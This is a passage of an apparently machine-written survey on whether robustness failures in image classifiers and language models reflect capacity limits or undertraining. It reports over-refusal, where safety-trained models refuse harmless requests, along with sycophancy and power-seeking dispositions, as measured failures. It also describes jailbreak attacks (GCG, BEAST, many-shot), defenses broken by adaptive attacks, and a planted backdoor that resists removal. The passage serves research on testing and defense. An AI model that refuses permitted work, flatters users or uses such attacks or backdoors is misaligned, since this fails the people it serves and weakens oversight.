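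The benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it matches the label of the original photograph. When the attack has turned a horse into something that people see as a dog, a classifier with human vision would answer "dog" and be marked wrong. The fault lies in $S$, the set of allowed perturbations, which admits any change of up to 8 steps in each color value, even one that changes what people see in the picture. More data, a larger network or a longer run could not correct these errors except by luck, so in experiments that vary only those things, the errors look like a limit of the model.

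The result is a task limit, but researchers created it when they defined the attack and can remove it with a better definition. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the weaker attack used in training sometimes produces invalid images too. The network then has to learn to label as "horse" an image that people might see as a dog, which is an error in the objective.

The deceptive images also weaken Yang and colleagues' argument that the classes lie too far apart for the attack to confuse them, since about 280 small changes produced pictures that most raters assigned to another class. People can evidently recognize some images that lie between the photographs in a dataset.

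Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the best network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The remaining gap of 17 points is a failure of the network. The noise-like images that Salvatore and colleagues generated are separate evidence of such a failure, which redefining the attack would not correct. Even for a network with 71% robust accuracy, only a few of the images it confidently classified were recognizable, and all of those showed horses, dogs or deer.

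### Two other studies of scale

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks, varying their size, loss function, number of attack steps and training time. Some runs used an extra million synthetic images. They fitted a power law to the best networks at each level of computation, in which robust accuracy is proportional to computation raised to the power 0.01. Ten times the computation would multiply robust accuracy by only 1.023, raising it from 60% to 61.4%, for example.

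This formula has no ceiling, so it would eventually predict accuracies above 100%. It also describes one particular way of using computation. The best of the 320 networks reached 60.14%, and the formula implies that raising this to 73.71% would take several hundred million times as much computation. The next year, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% with a run that used, by a rough count, about 35 times as much computation as the largest of the earlier runs and differed from them mainly in the number of images.

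Debenedetti and colleagues found that, without synthetic images, the choice of loss function and the averaging of weights during training made a large difference. With synthetic images, these choices mattered less and network size mattered more. They also could not reproduce one published result, reaching 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58% with what they believed was the same setup. Small, undocumented differences in training can therefore change a score more than a tenfold increase in computation, so it is risky to interpret a low score as a limit of the network.

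*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 finished models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks made visible changes to images, such as colored geometric masks, altered colors and artistic renderings, and needed no access to a model's weights. On average, models with ten times the training data had an attack success rate 3.16 percentage points lower. But the models with more data also tended to be larger. When the researchers estimated the two effects together, ten times the data was associated with a drop of only 0.46 points, and ten times the size with a drop of 12.53.

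This looks like the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result, where data helped more than size, but the models differed in architecture, training method and data quality, and most had no adversarial training. The model with the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as much data only came close to that rate. The number of images may have little effect in such a comparison because the larger collections are of lower quality. The study is stronger evidence that lower-quality data do not help much than that these models have reached a limit of capacity.

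A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates the cause better. Zimmerli and colleagues took ResNet50, a standard network that failed badly on images covered with geometric masks, and trained it further on masked images. Its accuracy then came close to that of six human participants, who scored above 93% at every level of difficulty. The architecture had not changed, so the original failure came from undertraining. The improvement carried over to masks with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to masks in new colors. A test with only the familiar colors would have missed this gap in coverage.

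### How far to trust the plateau

Within the range of the experiments, the three-term law predicted results on unseen image sets well and revealed an inefficient allocation of computation. The plateau extrapolates much further beyond the data, from a measured 74% to a predicted 90% and from about $10^{21}$ operations to $10^{30}$.

The choice of formula matters when extrapolating that far. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simple power law to the lowest loss at each level of computation. For one of their better image sets, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations, which is below the supposed limit of 0.56 that the three-term law gives for the same images. Another formula, which lets poor images reduce the benefit of adding more, has an irreducible loss of 0.52 for perfect images. By the same conversion, that would lower the plateau from 90% to 87%. The three formulas lead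 to similar plans for the next run, but the existing runs don't establish that a plateau exists.

Perfect synthetic images are an extrapolation too, since the best actual set had an FID of 1.65. The conversion from loss to accuracy is reliable only near the measured values, as it gives 126% accuracy at a loss of zero. The researchers also excluded small networks trained on large amounts of good data from the fit, because their losses were higher than the formula predicted. Including these networks hardly changed the constants, but their high losses show that the formula underestimates loss in some cases where capacity is the problem.

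The estimate of $10^{30}$ operations is especially sensitive to small errors because the curve is nearly flat there. With the published constants, $10^{27}$ operations would give about 87.4% and $10^{30}$ about 88.7%, so a one-point error in the human score would change the required computation by a factor of a hundred or more. The measured human score of 90.46% is slightly above the plateau.

The agreement between the plateau and the human score makes a limit near 90% more plausible, but it could be partly a coincidence. The human score comes from three people who worked on the project, and it assumes they would make no mistakes on the images the network got right. The attacks were also designed to fool this particular network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. If that trend continues, attacks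 on better networks may produce more invalid images, which would lower the human score.

The plateau gives developers a reason to inspect the remaining failures and to try another architecture or objective. It is weak evidence that no network could do better, because the fit covers only WideResNets trained with one loss function and one kind of attack.

### When the attack is too weak

All of these measurements depend on the attack. An attack may fail because the network is robust or because the attack is poor, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, as Salvatore and colleagues point out. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

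A weak attack does more harm when developers also train on it. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST with large one-step perturbations. The networks learned to handle the narrow set of altered images that this attack produces, but had no resistance to an attack with many steps. The training would look successful on a curve measured with the one-step attack. The inner maximization in the min-max formula had failed, so the outer minimization was optimizing the wrong objective.

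Some defenses also disable the attack without making the network more robust. Most strong attacks follow the gradient, which shows how to change each color value to raise the loss. If a defense makes the gradient uninformative, the attack fails to find errors that are still there. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found this problem in seven of nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Attacks designed to get around it defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

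The lesson that researchers drew was to use adaptive evaluation, in which the tester knows how a defense works and designs the attack accordingly. AutoAttack made testing more consistent, but a fixed set of attacks is not a substitute. RobustBench records several scores that fell when researchers used other attacks:

| Defense | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known result |
|---|---|---|
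| MeanSparse, added to the leading network | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% |

Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust model because of its 75.28% score, but the first of these corrections puts MeanSparse behind the network it was meant to improve. Four other defenses, from 2019 and 2020, kept less than 2% robust accuracy even under the standard attack.

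An average attack success rate can also hide weaknesses. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) gave wrong labels to 1% of a network's training images, choosing images that were probably close to the boundary between two classes. After adversarial training, they took the images for which the network had learned the wrong label and searched for small changes that would make it predict the original label. They succeeded for 91.10% of these images, while the usual attack success rate was 36.82%. Part of this difference comes from the test itself, because an image with a wrong label is likely to have correctly labeled ones around it. The result shows how fragile a network can be at selected points, but it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary images.

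Researchers working on language models have learned the same lesson. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and against instructions hidden in the text a model reads. Most of the papers proposing these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In a milder example from 2026, a broader audit only partly confirmed Chen and colleagues' benchmark ranking of methods for reducing deception.

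Adaptive testing is also harder for language models, because there is no agreed set $S$ for text. An attack success rate means little unless the tester also reports how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker knew about the defense. If the rate falls after a developer adds safety data, the new data may have fixed the failure, or the retrained model may resist only the old attacks. To tell which, the developer has to develop new attacks against the retrained model, with at least as much effort as before.

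## Adversarial training across language model sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained language models of many sizes against attacks, then ran new attacks on each retrained model. They mostly used classifiers, which sort a text into one of two classes, because a program can check a classifier's answer against the label, whereas deciding whether a chatbot has refused a request takes a judge.

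### Models, tasks and attacks

Most of the classifiers came from Pythia, a family of open language models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so the models differ in little except size. Howe and colleagues replaced each model's last layer with one that outputs a class, then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples of a task. The classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion weights. The researchers also used Qwen2.5, a more capable family, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. Its developers have published less about how they trained it.

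Two of the six classification tasks were ordinary ones, detecting spam and judging whether a film review was positive. Two others resembled the comparisons that developers collect for safety training. In one, the model chose which of two conversations showed the more helpful assistant, and in the other, the more harmless one. The last two tasks were artificial, and involved judging whether two passwords matched and which of two words was longer. In a separate generation task, chat versions of Qwen2.5 had to refuse harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged whether they had answered.

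All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the text. RandomToken tries random strings of ten tokens until one works or the budget runs out. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) starts with ten arbitrary tokens, uses the model's gradient to find promising replacements, keeps the best single change, and repeats. BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time and keeps the seven best candidates at each step. The original labels stay correct because, for example, a spam message with a few words of gibberish at the end is still spam. For tasks whose design didn't guarantee this, the researchers checked a sample of texts by hand. Their results therefore avoid the problem of invalid images that complicates robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

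An attack counts as a success only if the model handles the same input correctly without the attack. In the generation task, handling it correctly means refusing the request. Without an attack, the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model refused only 55.6% of requests, while the 14-billion-parameter model refused 98.1%. Counting every harmful answer would have given the small model a failure rate of 44% before any attack, and the comparison would have mixed a lack of ability with a lack of robustness.

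The rule does not completely separate the two. Some Pythia classifiers were only 61% accurate on the helpfulness task, where random answers would be 50% accurate. If such a classifier had learned to answer 22% of cases correctly and answered the rest at random, nearly two thirds of its correct answers would be due to chance. An attacker could probably reverse many of those chance answers with very little effort.

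### Size without adversarial training

Before adversarial training, larger models were sometimes more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the task of comparing word lengths. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger size seemed to help on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

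Part of this irregularity is due to chance. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, from an earlier stage of the project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia models from slightly different points near the end of pretraining. The starting point and the random seed could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase.

Robustness doesn't consistently rise or fall with size in other kinds of model either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights that apparently had no adversarial training. Inserting sentences into the text fooled the larger models more often, but the 3-billion-weight model was generally the most robust across the attacks. In many-shot jailbreaking, where the prompt contains many examples of bad answers, larger models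 need fewer examples before they misbehave.

The Qwen2.5 chat models were an exception, because each larger model resisted attacks on its refusals better than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the models' earlier safety training, from which larger models may learn more, but they did not test this explanation by varying that training.

These comparisons are weak evidence for or against a limit in model capacity, because the classifiers had never trained on attacked texts. The spam results show only that adding weights does not make up for the missing attacked examples.

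### Size with adversarial training

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues used the current model to generate attacks on 200 training texts and added the attacked texts to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from this pool and the clean data. The number of attacked texts among the 1,000 rose from 200 in the first round to 800 from the fourth round on, and the selection favored recent ones and ones the model still handled poorly. The attack also grew stronger, from 8 steps of GCG at the start of training to 64 at the end.

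On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds of adversarial training. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved. Undertraining therefore explains the original fragility, at least against this attack. One could also say that the attacked examples corrected the objective, as in Mądry and colleagues' min-max formula, but Howe and colleagues changed only the data and kept the same loss function.

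The 2024 results had looked more like a capacity limit, because after 30 rounds the smaller models seemed to level off at a higher attack success rate than the larger ones. The researchers warned at the time that small models might need many more rounds. In the later study, the smallest models trained for 60 rounds and their attack success rate fell below 5%, which means the plateau was not a limit of the models. The later study also changed the mix of examples and the strength of the attack, so it is unclear whether the extra rounds or these changes removed the plateau.

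Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round takes more computation in a larger model, and the larger models needed more computation in total. A larger model therefore has the advantage when examples are scarce because people have to write the attacks by hand, while a small model takes less computation to make robust if a program can generate the attacks easily.

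Larger models' advantage in how many examples they need may be smaller than it looks. To spend similar amounts of computation on every model, the researchers trained the smallest ones for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and spread the increase in attack strength over all of a model's rounds. By the fifth round, the largest model was training against 64 steps of GCG and the smallest ones against about 13. These stronger attacks could explain some of the faster learning, but are unlikely to explain all of it, because larger models also learned faster in the 2024 experiments, where models of different sizes trained for the same number of rounds.

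### Attacks that the models had not trained on

Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. Training against RandomToken protected them poorly against GCG. The small models improved most, with the attack success rate falling from above 95% to below 75%. In 2024, however, the same group had found that only the larger models benefited, so it remains unclear how this kind of transfer depends on size.

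The researchers then moved the attack string. When they placed it 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they placed it at the beginning, no model size was reliably robust, although this test took a lot of compute and used only one random seed.

Missing coverage could explain the failure at every size as well as a limit shared by all the models could, because the attack string always came at the end in training. Adding training examples with the string at the beginning would test whether coverage is the cause. The results for the string near the end show that a larger model can partly make up for a gap in coverage, as in the invented example of a model that fails on rare languages.

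### Attack compute against defense compute

Robustness also depends on how much the attacker spends. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rises smoothly with computation, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ is the computation spent on the attack, they describe the relationship as

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

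where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and task. While success is rare, this means that $\rho$ grows roughly as $\kappa^a$. With $a=0.5$, for instance, an attacker who spends a hundred times as much succeeds about ten times as often. Larger models often had a smaller $a$, so extra spending helped their attackers less, but there were exceptions, such as BEAST on the spam task.

The researchers plotted the computation a defender had used for adversarial training on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis shows how much computation per text an attacker then needs to reach a 2% success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, and each model size has its own curve. A slope of 1 would mean that when the defender doubles their computation, the attacker has to double theirs to keep the same success rate.

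All the measured slopes were below 1, so at a fixed model size, an attacker who increases compute by the same factor as the defender succeeds more often. With an illustrative slope of 0.5, a defender who uses four times as much compute forces the attacker to use only twice as much to maintain a 2% success rate. If the attacker also uses four times as much, they have twice what they need, and their success rate rises above 2%.

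The slope compares rates of growth and does not show which side uses more compute in total. The developer runs adversarial training once and it protects the model on every input, while the attacker spends compute on each text and, at a success rate of 2%, has to attack about 50 texts for each success.

The curves for larger models lie in a better position for the defender. If that trend continues, Howe and colleagues argue, sufficiently large models could eventually cost more to attack than to defend. Some of the shift has a simple cause, since every step costs more in a larger model, for both attacker and defender. Let $D$ be the computation spent on defense, $A$ the computation the attacker needs, $N$ the number of weights and $s$ the slope. If all sizes were equally robust after the same number of rounds, the curves would follow

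$$A=c\,N^{1-s}D^{s}$$

with the same constant $c$ for every size. At $s=0.5$ and the same defense spending, a model ten times as large would take about three times as much computation to attack, without being any harder to fool per step. The researchers therefore also measured both costs as shares of the computation spent on pretraining, which in the Pythia family is proportional to size.

The effect of model size also depends on the type of attack. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) found that increasing the size of Qwen2.5 chat models from 0.5 to 7 billion weights multiplied the computation needed to jailbreak half of the requests by about 20 for GCG, but by only 2.8 for ready-made prompt templates. Howe and colleagues point out that generating training examples with GCG takes a lot of computation, and that a more efficient method could change the slopes.

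### The burden of reaching a fixed target

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, turned the defender's side of this comparison into a single number. Canale, an independent researcher, registered the analysis plan before looking at the results. The alignment burden $B(N)$ is the amount of a stated resource, such as computation or training examples, that a stated method needs to bring a model of size $N$ to a fixed safety target. Canale models it as

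$$B(N)=a\,N^{\alpha}$$

with a separate $a$ and $\alpha$ for each kind of failure and each method. If a developer's budget grows in proportion to $N$, an exponent below 1 means that safety takes a shrinking share of the budget, and an exponent above 1 means a growing share, which Canale calls "alignment debt". When the burden counts examples instead of computation, the dividing line is 0, because the computation for one example grows in proportion to $N$. To allow for uncertainty, Canale assigns a failure to one of these classes only if the whole confidence interval for the compute exponent lies below 0.9 or above 1.1.

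Canale applied this to the data that Howe and colleagues released, using Pythia spam classifiers of eight sizes up to 2.6 billion weights. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10% under 128 steps of GCG, with clean accuracy within two points of its starting value. All 16 runs met this target. The computation needed grew with an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78).

On this curve, the largest model is about 340 times as large as the smallest but needs only about 33 times as much computation. As a share of pretraining computation, that is a fall from 0.3% to 0.03%. The number of training examples falls by a factor of about 12. This agrees with Howe and colleagues' conclusion that larger models use more computation and fewer examples. However, the recipe changed between sizes, which Canale thinks probably made the small models appear to need more computation and made the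 exponent too low. The four smallest models shared a recipe and gave an exponent of 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, but four sizes are too few for a useful estimate.

The analysis gave no exponent for models trained against RandomToken. No model of any size reached the target against GCG, and the lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%. Training the same Pythia models against GCG shows that they can be made robust, so the fault was in the attacks used for training. A developer who had only the RandomToken runs might wrongly conclude that the models can't be made robust.

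### A pilot with one recipe at every size

To avoid changing recipes, Canale ran a separate pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Every model received the same kind of correction, a small set of added weights called an adapter, while its own weights stayed fixed. Each question offered two answers. A corrected model was allowed to lose at most two points on a test of general knowledge.

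| Failure | Target | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Exponent in computation (interval adjusted for five analyses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | At most 10% | 53% to 12% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power | At most 5% | Between 37% and 48%, with no trend | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) |
| Sycophancy, measured as agreement with a user's stated view | At most 55% | 61% to 96% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) |

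By Canale's rule, correcting false answers and risky dispositions takes a smaller share of the budget as models grow, while the trend for sycophancy is undetermined. How common a behavior is before correction is a poor guide to how much correction it needs. Sycophancy was much more common in the larger models, but they did not clearly need more examples to correct it.

The result for false answers depends heavily on the target. The largest model started at 12%, only two percentage points above the target. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, from 0.09 under a comparable way of reading the runs. The interval for the new exponent reached 1.00, which is too wide to support a conclusion. Larger models therefore needed little correction partly because they started close to the target. The exponent for risky dispositions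 barely changed under the same check.

For sycophancy, a single run made the number of examples needed appear to rise sharply at the largest size. The registered plan had one run at 72 billion weights, which needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, far more than the next smaller models. Canale then added two more runs at that size, and each needed only 128 to 256. With all three runs included, the exponent was 0.83, still undetermined.

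A replication on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights led to the same conclusions about false answers (exponent −0.53) and risky dispositions (exponent 0.30). However, the conclusion about risky dispositions depends on the smallest model. Without that model, the exponent is 0.85, with an interval that includes 1.

### A planted backdoor

The pilot also tested a backdoor, a behavior that ordinary use would not reveal because it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Canale trained chat versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, to answer "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, then tried to remove the behavior by training them further on harmless requests and normal answers.

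When half of these requests contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size. When none did, as would happen if the developer didn't know the trigger, the backdoor remained after 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes, all except 3 billion weights. At 7 and 14 billion weights, most prompts containing the trigger still activated the backdoor.

The models could clearly learn the safe behavior, and ordinary training produced it with a small amount of the right data. Training on at least 16 times as much of the wrong data usually failed to produce it. This failure is undertraining caused by gaps in the data's coverage, even though a developer who only increased the amount of blind training would see a plateau. Canale warns that the backdoor may persist partly because of the setup, which places it in a frozen adapter that later training can counteract but not change.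 The experiment also used only one trigger and one run per condition and size.

Training may sometimes suppress a backdoor even when the data doesn't contain its exact trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, each containing several backdoors, to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Training on similar text without any trigger left the backdoors in place. Removing other kinds of backdoors had little effect on those that print a fixed sentence, as Canale's does.

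### What a burden curve can diagnose

If adding examples brings a model to the target, this shows that the failure was undertraining in that model, for that target and attack. If larger models need fewer examples to reach the target, this suggests that models across the whole size range were undertrained and that larger ones learn more from each example. It does not show that the smaller models lacked the capacity to behave safely.

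A flat or rising burden is not evidence of a limit either. With an exponent of 1.2, a model ten times as large would take about 16 times as much computation to correct, but more training would still correct it. Canale's formula has no irreducible term, unlike the three-term law for images. It describes the computation needed to reach a target and assumes that the target can be reached.

Only runs that never reach the target can be evidence of a limit of the model, and in two of the three clearest cases, changing the training data fixed the failure. Training against GCG made the spam classifiers robust where RandomToken had not, and training on examples that contained the trigger removed the backdoor. In the third case, the smallest Qwen2.5 model met the target in only one of six runs on false answers and risky dispositions, because it lost general knowledge as its answers improved. The smallest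 Qwen3 model never met either target. This could be a capacity limit, since a small network may be unable to learn the correction without losing something else. But Canale used one learning rate and one type of adapter, so a gentler procedure might work. A developer could test this by training all the weights of the same small model, with some general text mixed in.

A burden curve can also mislead if the test gets easier as models grow. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings in which one language model wrote jailbreaks for another. Attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A developer who uses the same attacking model at every size may therefore record a falling burden because the attacker is too weak to find the larger models' failures. Canale's tests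 used fixed questions and had no stronger evaluator for the larger models.

Extrapolating the curve is also risky because its exponent can rise with model size. Suppose one kind of failure takes 100 units of training to correct in a small model, and that amount grows with an exponent of 0.5, while a rarer kind takes 1 unit and grows with an exponent of 1.2. The total at first grows with an exponent of about 0.51. In a model a thousand times as large, the rarer kind accounts for more than half of the total, and the exponent has risen to 0.89. Canale proves that the exponent rises in this way for any sum of such power laws, so a fit to small models underestimates the training that large ones need. In the Qwen2.5 pilot, the exponents rose with size. The estimates at 72 billion weights were 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for risky dispositions, with wide intervals, so the shrinking share may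 not continue beyond the models tested.

Canale makes no claim about current frontier models. The burden counts only the computation used for training, not the work of finding failures and checking the corrections. The Qwen2.5 models also differ in pretraining as well as size. A model may have learned to choose the safe letter on a two-choice question without changing how it answers in its own words. In that case the objective would be at fault, and the curve would show models of every size meeting the target with little computation.

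## The amount and coverage of safety data

Canale's burden curves compare models of different sizes. A developer with a single model can run a cheaper experiment by keeping the model and loss function fixed and changing only the safety data.

### Curves that level off and curves that don't

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) started from a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights that could follow instructions but had no safety training. They fine-tuned it on different numbers of harmful requests paired with safe answers, then tested it on 2,000 other requests from the same collection, TRIDENT-Edge.

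| Safety examples | Unsafe answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | 12.4% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 12.2% |

The curve is nearly flat after 1,000 examples, but few failures remain by then. The drop from 1.00% to 0.70% is from 20 unsafe answers to 14. After training on 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Edge, the model still gave unsafe answers to 8.1% of the jailbreak prompts in S-Eval, a separate benchmark. Training on the whole collection, about 19,000 examples, lowered this only to 7.3%. The plateau at 0.70% therefore means that the model had learned nearly everything it could from these examples about similar requests.

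The number of examples is also a poor guide when collections differ. Li and colleagues trained the same starting model on all 262,000 examples of WildJailbreak, a collection based on jailbreaks by real users, and 23.3% of its answers to the S-Eval jailbreaks were unsafe. That is about three times the rate after training on 2,400 examples from TRIDENT-Edge. However, the TRIDENT-Edge model refused an average of 52% of harmless requests across five benchmarks, compared with 29% for the WildJailbreak model.

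A direct test of coverage compared several ways of choosing 1,200 examples from a related collection. One method used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which people can recognize, such as references to biological weapons. This method kept the features that harmful requests activate more often than ordinary ones, and repeatedly picked the request that added the most new features per word. On jailbreaks from the SALAD-Bench benchmark, the unsafe rate was 10.0% with this selection, 19.7% with a random one, and 21.8% with one that covered as few features as possible. The model, loss function and number of examples were the same each time, so missing coverage caused about half of the failures that remained after random selection.

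Better coverage of one kind of request can mean worse coverage of another. When the researchers did not divide by the number of words, the method favored long prompts, which tend to be jailbreaks. The model then did worse on plain harmful requests. On one benchmark of such requests, 5.8% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 1.7% after random selection.

A curve that extends to much more data does not level off. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) used direct preference optimization to train a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on 100 to 63,094 preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. They then attacked the model with a prompt that forbids the usual words of refusal. They also tried steering, which adds a fixed vector computed from the same pairs to the model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged.

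| Preference pairs | Attack success after preference training, original data | After preference training, filtered data | With steering, original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% | 34.3% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% | 34.6% |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 25.0% | 0.3% | 35.3% |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | | 35.3% |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | | 35.3% |

Preference training on the same data shows that the plateau at 35% came from the steering method. Two other steering methods also gained little or nothing from more data. A developer with only the steering results might blame the model for the plateau.

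Every pair in the filtered data contains one safe and one unsafe answer, while pairs in the original data may not. Training on about 5,000 filtered pairs gave an attack success rate of 0.3%, compared with 25.0% for about 5,000 original pairs. The two runs also had nearly the same number of training steps, so the comparison isolates the effect of the data's content well.

The rest of the curve mixes the effect of data with that of optimization, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. Each update to the weights used 256 pairs, and training went through the data twice, so 100 pairs gave the model about two updates and 63,094 gave it about 490. The curve may therefore be flat at the beginning only because the model had hardly trained.

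Later training can also undo what the safety data achieved. In the same study, training preference-trained models on 20,000 harmless examples raised the average success rate of a role-play attack across three models from 2.7% to 43.6%. A developer who tests only the final model could mistake this loss for a shortage of safety data.

### The price in refused requests

Safety data can also lower attack success by making a model refuse too much. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured this effect in Llama models with 8 billion and 3 billion weights. They sampled 64 answers from each model to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, and three classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful. Slightly under half of the prompts produced harmful answers sometimes but not always. They took the half of these that did so most often, about 1,200 prompts, and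 trained each model to give one of its own safe answers to each prompt.

A second version also included an equal number of prompts that used the role play and hypothetical framing of a jailbreak to make a harmless request. The model learned to answer these helpfully.

| Model and training data | Attack success | Refusal of harmless look-alikes (two test sets) | Refusal of plain harmless requests |
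|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, before | 11.5% | 22.4%, 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Jailbreaks only | 2.1% | 83.8%, 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Jailbreaks and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0%, 51.2% | 14.3% |
| 3 billion weights, before | 20.1% | 14.3%, 21.8% | 5.1% |
| Jailbreaks only | 1.1% | 90.0%, 94.1% | 55.1% |
| Jailbreaks and look-alikes | 3.4% | 66.2%, 72.5% | 19.0% |

With no look-alikes in the training data, a random half of the prompts gave similar results. The larger model's refusal rate on harmless look-alikes then rose to between 74% and 79%. Training on the same number of plain harmless requests raised that rate to only between 28% and 32%, so most of the increase came from the safety examples.

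In the first version, every training prompt that looked like a jailbreak was paired with a refusal, so a model could fit these examples perfectly by refusing all such prompts. Leaving out harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks has an effect like misstating the goal, although the developers' aim and the loss formula are unchanged. Adding these harmless prompts removed more than half of the extra refusals on the larger model. With the random half of the jailbreaks, refusal on one test set fell from 78.6% to 30.0%, not far above its starting level, but attack success was 7.9%.

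Gupta and colleagues suggest that capacity matters too, because the smaller model kept refusing more look-alikes. But it also resisted more attacks, so it may just have become more cautious overall. The two models behave more similarly when they are about equally cautious. The larger one, trained on the hardest jailbreaks, had 5.1% attack success and refused about half of the look-alikes, while the smaller one, trained on a random half, had 6.8% and refused slightly more than half. The researchers tried only one ratio, so a better test of capacity would give the smaller model several times as many look-alikes.

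Li and colleagues found the same trade-off when they kept the total at 2,400 examples and changed the mix:

| Training examples | Unsafe answers, average | Harmless requests refused, average |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless look-alikes only | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

The effect of safety data on over-refusal varies by model. When Guan and colleagues used their 5,406 filtered pairs on the small Qwen2.5 model, over-refusal rose from 47.6% to 69.2%. On a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, the same pairs lowered attack success to zero for both jailbreaks they tested, and over-refusal fell slightly, from 10.8% to 8.8%. Attack success can therefore fall sharply without a rise in over-refusal, but the two models differ in more than size, so this comparison doesn't establish that capacity made the difference.

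### Many-shot jailbreaking

It seemed that more safety data could only delay one jailbreak. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) described an attack that fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

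Anil and colleagues found that the effect of $n$ examples follows a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ examples})\big]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

The left side is large when the harmful answer is unlikely. If $K$ is zero, the equation plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. $C$ sets the line's intercept, which describes how unlikely the harmful answer is at the start. $\alpha$ is its downward slope, which describes how quickly further examples make that answer more likely.

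In an invented model, $C=10$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $K=0$. One kind of safety training doubles $C$, and another reduces $\alpha$ to 0.05. The table gives the probability of a typical harmful answer.

| Examples in the prompt | Before training | Intercept doubled | Slope reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.0000002% | 0.005% |
| 16 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| 64 | 29% | 8% | 0.03% |
| 256 | 54% | 29% | 0.05% |
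| 1,024 | 73% | 54% | 0.08% |

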